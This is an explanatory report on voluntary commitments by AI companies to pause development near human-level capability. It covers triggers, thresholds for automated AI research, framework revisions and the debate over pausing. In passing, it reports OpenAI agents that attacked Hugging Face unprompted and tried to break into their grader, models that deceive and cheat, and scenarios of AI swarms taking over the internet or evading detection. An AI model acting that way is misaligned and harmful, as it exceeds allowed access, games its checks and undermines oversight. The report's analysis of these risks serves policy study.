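# Voluntary commitments to pause AI development near human-level capability: what would trigger them and whether they would be kept

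## What a pause commitment is and who has made one

A pause commitment is a public promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to stop or delay training or deploying its models if a stated condition is met. The condition is usually that a model has a dangerous ability before adequate safeguards exist, in which case the company promises to hold the model back until they do. Several of the largest AI companies have made such voluntary promises since 2023. Some have since rewritten them, most notably Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

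The companies in question are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training begins with pretraining, a very large computation in which a neural network learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Further rounds of training then shape the model's behaviour and improve its skills. The result is a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model and may be able to remove its safeguards, which is why theft of weights is a major concern in these policies. Deployment means releasing the model to customers (external deployment) or giving it to staff (internal deployment), who use it for work that includes building the next model. A company can stop at any of these points, and a promise not to release a model does not prevent the company from training it.

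In this report, human-level capability means performance that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and company policies use narrower criteria. One test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is whether the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. One risk tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models whose impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks".

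People talk about pausing at this level of ability because AI research is intellectual work, and a model that can do it can help build a better model, which can help more with the next one. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement. The worry is that capability would then grow faster than anyone's ability to check it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the cycle has started. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing part in building its successors.

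### From an open letter to conditional promises

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. The proposed pause would have started immediately and run for a fixed term, regardless of what models could do at the time.

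Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a significant way, so they could teach researchers little about alignment, the work of making a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. He thinks today's models can teach much more, and he now wants to slow down. His company would have had to stop in 2023, which is a reason for caution about his judgement. Still, his argument points to a gap in the 2023 letter, which proposed a six-month pause. Its critics wanted to know what would be different at the end of it.

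In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the earliest example of what are now called safety frameworks, which are published policies that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. As Anthropic (2026) describes the original design, a model that passed a certain capability level would require stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of its weights. The company named these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. If a model was going to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would halt development and deployment until they were. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace this history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, and count eleven other companies that had adopted similar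 frameworks by early 2026.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop these ideas in 2023, described their general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He called them if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development as needed to ensure this. His example is a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get that advice out of it, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. The theft condition also limits training, because a company that cannot store such a model securely should not have it at all, and so must stop before training produces one. Karnofsky therefore expected developers to pause at the first warning signs, before a model had the capability.

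Karnofsky's main reason for making the promise conditional was political. People who disagree sharply about whether dangerous capabilities are close can still agree to an if-then commitment. Those who expect the capability soon get safeguards soon, while those who expect it late or never agree to little more than some testing. A conditional rule also lets companies skip safeguards that harmless models do not need. It helps with planning too, because evaluators know which ability to test for and security teams know roughly what they must have ready and by when. Karnofsky also hoped that companies would find out by trial which rules were workable, so that regulators could later adopt rules that had already been tried in practice.

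Events since then support the planning argument better than the political one. Anthropic says its policy led it to build classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, in time to activate its third safety level in May 2025. It also reports that its thresholds did little to create agreement about risk, because models approached them without clearly passing them. This is perhaps to be expected, since people with opposite forecasts can sign the same conditional promise and then disagree about whether the condition has been met when it draws near. Karnofsky himself later led the rewrite that removed the pause from Anthropic's policy.

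### The five parts of a commitment

Any pause commitment, conditional or not, needs a trigger, a test for the trigger, an action to take, a condition for resuming, and a rule for amending the promise. A promise that omits one of these still has meaning, but the company can decide that part for itself when the time comes.

The trigger is the condition that brings the promise into force. In Karnofsky's scheme it is a capability threshold, something a model is able to do. OpenAI's trigger for deployment is residual risk, the danger left over after safeguards, so whether the company must act depends partly on its opinion of its own safeguards. Anthropic's present promises to delay also depend on whether its rivals are far behind or have strong safeguards of their own. Anthropic does not control these facts, and it concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether the scenario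 applies and will have to use its best judgement.

Developers need tests because they cannot see what a model is capable of by inspecting it. In Karnofsky's example, the ideal test would be to give the model to determined novices and see whether they managed to make and release a weapon, but nobody can run that test. Developers instead use easier tests, such as sets of questions, and can leave a buffer by acting when results suggest that the model is near the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that competitors' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, must also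 approve the assessment.

A pause can apply to training, internal use or release. Holding back a release costs revenue, restricting internal use slows the company's own research, and delaying training puts back the next model. Anthropic disclosed examples of all three in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on two other measures: a hold on general releases until the company's misuse classifiers improved, and a limit on staff use of one frontier model during testing. Amodei described the pretraining delay as a precaution, not a response to a security incident. The delay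 shows that a company can pause without having promised to.

The conditions for resuming work get less attention than the triggers for a pause but deserve more. The 2023 letter tied resumption to a date. Under an if-then commitment, work resumes when the safeguards are ready, however long that takes. Anthropic now commits to a delay if it has, or will imminently have, a model past its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the delay before the safety work is finished.

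The last part is the rule for amendment, which determines how far the other four parts can be relied on over time. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version and a record of what changed by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give the public advance notice. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in such a fast-moving field, and several of the changes tightened outside review, but a company that can amend a commitment without advance notice will seldom need to break it.

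### Pausing, pacing and degrees of promise

Since the autumn of 2026, much of the discussion has been about pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without halting development. As Amodei describes it, training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. One method is a waiting period. According to Lotz, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. This rule restricts one use of a finished model and does not pause training, although a much longer wait would begin to resemble a pause for a company that relied on its newest model for most of its research.

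Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited the danger that authoritarian states would build the technology first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that AI can be built safely. He added in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That remark has only two of the five parts of a commitment, a trigger (a change of mind) and an action. It includes no test that an outsider could apply and no conditions for resuming work, so it is a stated intention, perhaps a sincere one, but not a commitment that anyone could hold the company to.

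A voluntary commitment is binding, in the sense that matters here, if its wording leaves the company no choice once the condition is met, whether or not a court could enforce it. A stated intention keeps the choice open, and a recommendation to others binds nobody, including the company that makes it. All three can appear within a few pages of one document, and Anthropic is unusually open about which is which. It commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now. It describes the public goals in its separate Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments". It also recommends measures that it believes would keep catastrophic risk low if the whole industry took them, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

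The distinction had practical consequences in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company based this judgment on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The 2023 policy required a pause if the company reached a threshold without the matching safeguards. Under the present policy, the company's own plan at this point consists of security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment assessments and published risk reports. It must delay only in the scenarios that involve competitors. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

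People disagree about whether Anthropic's original promise was binding or conditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which reads as binding. Karnofsky later wrote of "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the old policy was conditional in principle, because a clause let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They also hold that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Both points seem right, since the exception was in a footnote and the opening sentence gave readers little reason to look for it.

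### The wording, earlier and now

By mid-2024, sixteen companies had announced that they would write safety frameworks (the Seoul commitments), and Karnofsky counted three that had already published relatively detailed ones: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table shows these three companies' earlier language on stopping alongside the later documents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Developer and document | Date | Undertaking on stopping | Strength | Covers |
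|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | May 2025, superseded | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Firm, with an escape clause | Training and release |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | July 2026, current | Delay if clearly ahead of all rivals, or if all rivals at that level have strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match | Firm in those two scenarios; elsewhere an intention to "strongly consider pausing" | Training and release |
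| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, as the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes it | 2024 wording | No release above "medium" risk after safeguards; no further development above "high" | Firm | Training and release, at different levels |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Undated | No deployment while residual risk exceeds acceptable levels | Firm on deployment | Chiefly release |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, as the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes it | 2024 wording | Put deployment or development on hold if safeguards are not ready, or add further protocols | Leaves an alternative to pausing | Training and release |

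Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its newest policy on December 2, 2026. According to its change log, in April 2026, five weeks after dropping the pause commitment, the company updated its policy on strongly considering a pause to make clear that it might pause even where its promises about competitors did not apply. It described that round of changes as mostly clarification.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The newer Frontier Governance Framework therefore does not by itself show that OpenAI has given up the 2024 rule on further development. Under the newer framework, if a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy it until additional safeguards reduce the risk. The framework is less direct about training. OpenAI may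 approve a model for continued development and internal use if the risk is within acceptable levels, which suggests that it might not approve a model whose risk is higher. But OpenAI does not explicitly state in its rules on assessing and mitigating risk that it would then stop training.

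## The case for and against pausing near human-level capability

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies to models that can automate AI research, a threshold close to human-level capability. Some informed people defend pausing at that point, while others argue for pausing sooner, later or never. Their arguments affect whether companies will keep such promises, since executives who come to believe that a pause would do harm have a sincere reason to abandon it.

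### Why stop at this stage

Amodei's main objection to the 2023 proposal is that researchers can study a fault only in a model that has it. He compares alignment work on the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, models could deceive, cheat and attack computer systems. His main example is from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that graded their work.

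The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds the same idea into a mathematical model. His pause begins when AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly what human-level capability means here) becomes available and ends when its developers deploy it at scale. He assumes that safety research moves at a moderate pace before AGI exists, because researchers have only weaker systems to work on. Once AGI is available, he assumes a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for some weeks or months as researchers probe the real system in confinement and raise its capabilities slowly. Progress stays fairly fast for about another year, with help from the AI itself, then returns to its earlier pace for several years before becoming very slow. On this schedule, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios, it is better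 to develop AGI faster so that the windfall starts sooner.

Bostrom assumes this schedule and does not measure it. If safety research on a finished human-level system were no faster than research on its predecessors, there would be little reason to wait for that system before pausing. The argument can also be used to argue for speed. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) listed it among the reasons people gave her for not slowing down. They suggested that perhaps developers should advance to the brink of dangerous AI, then halt and turn to safety.

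It also favours pausing after training, because researchers need a finished model to study. The company would train the model, then hold back its release and most of its internal use. Karnofsky's concern about theft is a reason to stop earlier, before training produces weights the company cannot protect. A company can give researchers a finished model and also guard against theft only if its security is ready before training ends.

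Another reason to stop at this stage is that AI research may soon speed itself up. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a company where people still choose which problems to study and which results to trust, while Claude models do a growing share of the rest. If models take over those choices too, the pace of progress will depend mainly on computing power. People would mostly check the results, and checking is already a slow step at Anthropic. Favaro and Clark also worry that rare faults in today's models could multiply as the models build their successors. Before research speeds up, a developer has more time between noticing a problem and facing a much stronger model. Amodei thinks that time is already short. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take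 over the entire internet.

The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group that studies internet policy, disputes the forecast behind this argument. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research against the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Favaro and Clark think progress is unlikely to stall but allow that it could, for instance if more data and computing power do not produce good research judgement. If it does stall, the case for stopping near human level depends only on how much researchers can learn from the models.

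Safety researchers could probably learn a good deal during a pause, partly because the models can do some of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Even so, a month of safety research with such help should yield more than a month in 2023 did.

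A few weeks may be enough to improve a misuse classifier, but no legislature will decide in that time how society should use a technology that changes as fast as AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a full day to greet another tree. He notes that within four years, AI models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

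### What waiting costs

Bostrom also makes the most detailed case against waiting long. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to risk surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to make most of these deaths avoidable by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is the life expectancy of someone who permanently kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability x, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years people would gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about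 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it has little bearing on a short pause. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall over time as safety work advances. A person with an average of 40 years left to live has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, a year's wait is worthwhile when it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. If the risk starts at 5%, the wait has to cut it by about half. Long waits are worthwhile only when the risk is high and research keeps reducing it.

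These figures cover only people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, but notes his earlier result that even very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake if they reduce the risk of extinction. A pause may also delay cures by less than it delays AI. Doctors and biologists could keep using the models they already have, and as Favaro and Clark point out, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

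A pause would still mean losing real benefits, such as earlier cures for disease. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. Societies have accepted such losses before. One of Grace's examples of restraint is a US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She cites the ban to show that holding back a valuable technology is not unusual, but it is equally good evidence of how much harm caution can do.

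The other large cost is losing a lead. Anthropic argues that if a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe. In a separate paper on competition with China, it argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they now have a substantial lead in computing power. It is uncertain how much time that lead would give them. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The newsletter mtslive, in *America First*, suggests that if US companies slowed down together, progress on openly released models elsewhere would probably slow as well, preserving much of the lead, though it calls this speculation.

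A company losing its lead is a different harm from its country losing its lead. If Anthropic alone stopped, the lead would pass first to another American company. An authoritarian state would benefit only if the pause covered most American developers, or if the company that took the lead were worse than Anthropic at protecting its weights and methods from theft.

### How a pause could lead to a sudden jump

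A pause could also make later progress more abrupt, through a mechanism usually called an overhang. What a model can do depends mainly on how much computing power its developer uses to train it and how good the training methods are. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these improves threefold every year, so that training becomes nine times as effective each year. Without a pause, developers move up in stages, and at each stage they and everyone else find out what goes wrong.

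Suppose all developers stop training stronger models for two years, while manufacturers keep making chips, companies keep building data centres, and researchers keep finding better methods in small experiments. At the end of the two years, developers have nine times the computing power and methods nine times as good, so the next model can have 81 times the effective training of the last one. Developers reach that level in a single step, with no experience of anything in between, and no later than they would have without a pause. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could do more harm than good. In his extreme version, the pause holds until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can control them.

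Several things could prevent this chain of events. A short pause builds up very little, with six weeks adding a factor of about 1.3 on the same assumptions. A pause by one company leaves no large unused stock, because its rivals keep using their own chips and ideas. Developers could also restart in small steps and test the model after each one, although they would face pressure to use capacity they had already paid for.

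A pause might also lead investors to stop funding AI. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's rapid progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" in which the only remaining progress came from slow improvements in chips. wolajacy offers this as a reason never to pause. But this argument conflicts with the overhang objection, because companies that have lost their funding do not stockpile chips. The more likely a long winter is, the less likely a sudden jump becomes. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) sees little risk that people would stop and then fail to restart for an extremely long time, because they are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable.

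During a pause, ideas may also accumulate more slowly than chips. According to Favaro and Clark, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and developers cannot do this with larger models while they are not training any. Near human-level capability, however, ideas could accumulate faster than ever if companies keep using their newest models for capabilities research during the pause. This would hardly have mattered in 2023, because models did so little of the research. A pause now has to restrict that research as well as training runs, or it will add to the jump in capabilities that it is supposed to prevent.

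### Stopping sooner and for longer

Other critics think that a pause near human-level capability would come too late, partly because developers may pass the dangerous point without noticing. In a reply to Grace's 2022 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether people should build an AI that is 1% better than the current best. He argued that this usually goes well and produces something useful, so there is always a good reason to take the next step, including the one that proves fatal.

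The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, knowing that there is a precipice but not where. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe course is to stop the car. After Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period, Häggström revised the slower speed from 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and he thinks six generations may be too generous.

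Häggström's principle is that anyone on track to destroy the world must take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. Amodei does not accept that he is on that track. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of dice with fixed odds, and believes that careful developers can make the risks "very small". He too says he would stop if he thought AI could not be built safely, so the two men disagree mainly about how great the danger is. The metaphor of a car heading for a precipice also leaves out the other drivers. If several companies are heading for the same precipice and any one of them can take everybody over it, stopping one car removes only one source of danger. Häggström would say that the driver should stop anyway. It is hard to dispute that the driver owes this to others, but the argument is weaker as a claim about how much safer everyone would be.

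The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, addresses competition with China in its reply to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The reply calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Under this plan, the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, American developers should resume, but as slowly as they can without losing, while the United States tries to slow China down.

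This plan accounts for Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state will build the technology first, since it allows work to restart if diplomacy fails. Its weakness is that diplomacy may take too long. If the American lead is about six months, negotiators would have to judge within that time whether China was willing to make a deal, and arms control talks have rarely moved that quickly.

The deeper disagreement is over how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland writes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up safety research. If Lifland is right, the United States cannot gain enough time by itself, because its lead over China is far too short.

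Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, want a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI development before it produced systems that could automate AI research. Their draft agreement bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The upper limit was low even when they wrote in 2025, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about four times as many operations. They set it there because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could otherwise keep raising capability under a fixed limit on computing. The limits on training and on algorithm research would both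 reduce an overhang.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede much of what Amodei says against a pause. They accept that their agreement would give up benefits and the American lead, that it would carry some risk of authoritarian control, and that the political will for it does not exist. They still think it is worth pursuing because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and they point out that Amodei himself has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. Bostrom calculates that people alive today would gain from launching superintelligence at any risk in that range. His calculation leaves out people not yet born, and Scher and colleagues hold that the loss of all humanity would outweigh any cure AI could bring.

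They proposed that the halt begin before AI could automate AI research. A year later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for that ability. If the company is right, the halt would now have to begin almost at once.

Amodei's phrase "both infeasible and undesirable" combines two claims that need different evidence. The benefits of AI, and his belief that it can be built safely, are reasons to think a pause undesirable, not infeasible. The existence of authoritarian rivals could make a pause infeasible, but only if it needs their cooperation. A company can stop its own work whenever it likes. Favaro and Clark describe a pause by one laboratory as "achievable immediately", though they say it accomplishes much less.

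### What the arguments depend on

Many of these objections apply to one kind of pause and miss another.

| Argument | Who pauses | How long | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-human models are worth studying | Holds for one company or many | Most of the gain comes early, if Bostrom's schedule is right | Decisive |
| Delay costs lives | Strongest if everyone pauses | Cost grows with length | Matters if the time makes AI safer |
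| Less careful developers gain the lead | Applies if one company or country pauses alone | Cost grows as the lead runs out | Safety results help more if rivals adopt them |
| Stored-up progress causes a jump | Requires most developers to pause | Small for weeks, large for years | Depends on whether capability research continues |
| Developers may miss the dangerous point | Holds for one company or many | Concerns the starting date | Better tests would weaken it |
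| A short pause is too little | Holds for one company or many | Decisive | Depends on how fast safety research can go |

The objections about lives lost and progress building up during a pause are strongest against a worldwide pause, because if only one company stops, its rivals keep developing medicines and using the available chips and ideas. The objection about losing the lead is strongest when a company pauses alone. Critics can therefore seldom use all three objections against the same proposal.

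A pause by one company can also be limited. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop frontier training and move its staff to alignment and product work, then resume training if others do not follow. Resuming limits how much of its lead the company can lose. The pause also gives rivals and governments something to respond to, though the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether they were responding.

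Another proposal is for the safer companies to race ahead now and pause late. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin attributes this plan to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In Buterin's summary, the companies that care most about alignment widen their lead, then agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They make one system as safe as they can and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin objects that every competitor can think of itself as the good one, and that the plan is in practice the same as a plain race for dominance.

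Alexander describes his position more mildly in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second, and accepts that the companies might fail to agree. Zvi Mowshowitz, a firm critic, agrees with him in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would have to come about without one.

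Pausing late requires a lead over competitors, which a developer may not have. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is in effect planning a late pause and will probably have a lead of less than a month. In Bostrom's model, the period of very rapid safety progress lasts weeks to months, so a one-month pause might capture some of it. It would not cover the year of fairly fast progress that follows, let alone the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

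One reason not to fix the length of a pause in advance is that the right length depends on what researchers find. In a later version of his model, Bostrom adds safety tests. Developers do not know how dangerous their system is, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy in this model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which works better than any fixed delay. Bostrom says the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

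## How the trigger is defined

Human-level capability is the obvious trigger for a pause, but leading AI developers do not agree on what it is. OpenAI's Charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a lower standard, "minimal AGI", which an artificial agent meets if it can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder and the company's chief executive, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including originality of a kind that few people have. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity,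 which Einstein completed in 1915.

A model that writes software, prepares tax returns and drafts contracts better than most professionals could meet OpenAI's definition even if it cannot follow a ball hidden under one of three moving cups, because few jobs require that skill. It would fail Legg's definition, because almost anyone can follow the ball. A model that matches an ordinary adult at every mental task would meet Legg's definition but fail OpenAI's, because an ordinary adult cannot do most skilled jobs as well as trained workers. Neither model would be likely to derive general relativity.

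Defining the trigger by most tasks overlooks a model's weaknesses, while requiring every ability lets a single weakness delay the trigger, however strong the model is elsewhere. For a pause, the delay is the worse mistake because the danger comes from what a model does best. For example, a model that can break into any computer network is just as dangerous if it is bad at an unrelated visual task.

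OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows for uneven capabilities. A model in the expert-equivalent tier for loss of control "may still have relative strengths and weaknesses". But the description of that tier also includes reliably evading detection, so a model with expert skills that can't do this meets only part of the description. In the tier above, a model is superior to the most expert humans in most complex projects. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement.

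### Automated AI research as the substitute

Companies have written their most definite triggers for self-improvement, based on how much AI research and development (R&D) their models can do. This condition is usually called automated AI R&D. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI R&D. It considers this work easier to assess and well suited to models' strengths, and it expects that faster AI research could quickly lead to all the other dangers. A company can also compare the models with its own staff and records, which it could not do for energy or robotics.

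This trigger is awkward because companies are trying to reach it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, puts building an automated AI researcher first in its list of the company's goals. That month, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by OpenAI's own account, its agents were already doing three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers.

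OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI must then have security controls that meet a set standard, but it does not have to stop development.

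OpenAI classes a model as Critical when it can fully automate AI R&D, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and that this pace is sustained for several months. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

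The lagging indicator would confirm the danger late. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to be sure the pace was holding would have gone through about three more generations. The leading indicator, a "superhuman" research scientist, should come sooner, but OpenAI does not define it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that models already outperform people in narrow ways, and that OpenAI gives no criterion for what more is required. It also objects that OpenAI never defines the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. If the commitment is read literally, the halt could end as soon as OpenAI had specified those safeguards. But elsewhere the framework requires safeguards for any Critical model during development, so OpenAI presumably means to have them working before it resumes.

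Loose wording has already caused a dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another view in the article was that the threshold might require a more severe class of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. The words "all severity levels" can be read either way, and OpenAI decides which reading applies.

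OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical cyber threshold, and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two comparable levels. One applies when developers have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. The other applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", whereas OpenAI says five times and Anthropic says twice.

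### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI R&D in October 2024 and has rewritten it four times since.

| Version | Date | When models reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | They can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: they can fully automate entry-level AI research. Upper level: they can dramatically speed up effective scaling |
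| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | They could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress is twice what Anthropic would expect without AI's help |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but faster progress counts only if it is also twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed significantly |

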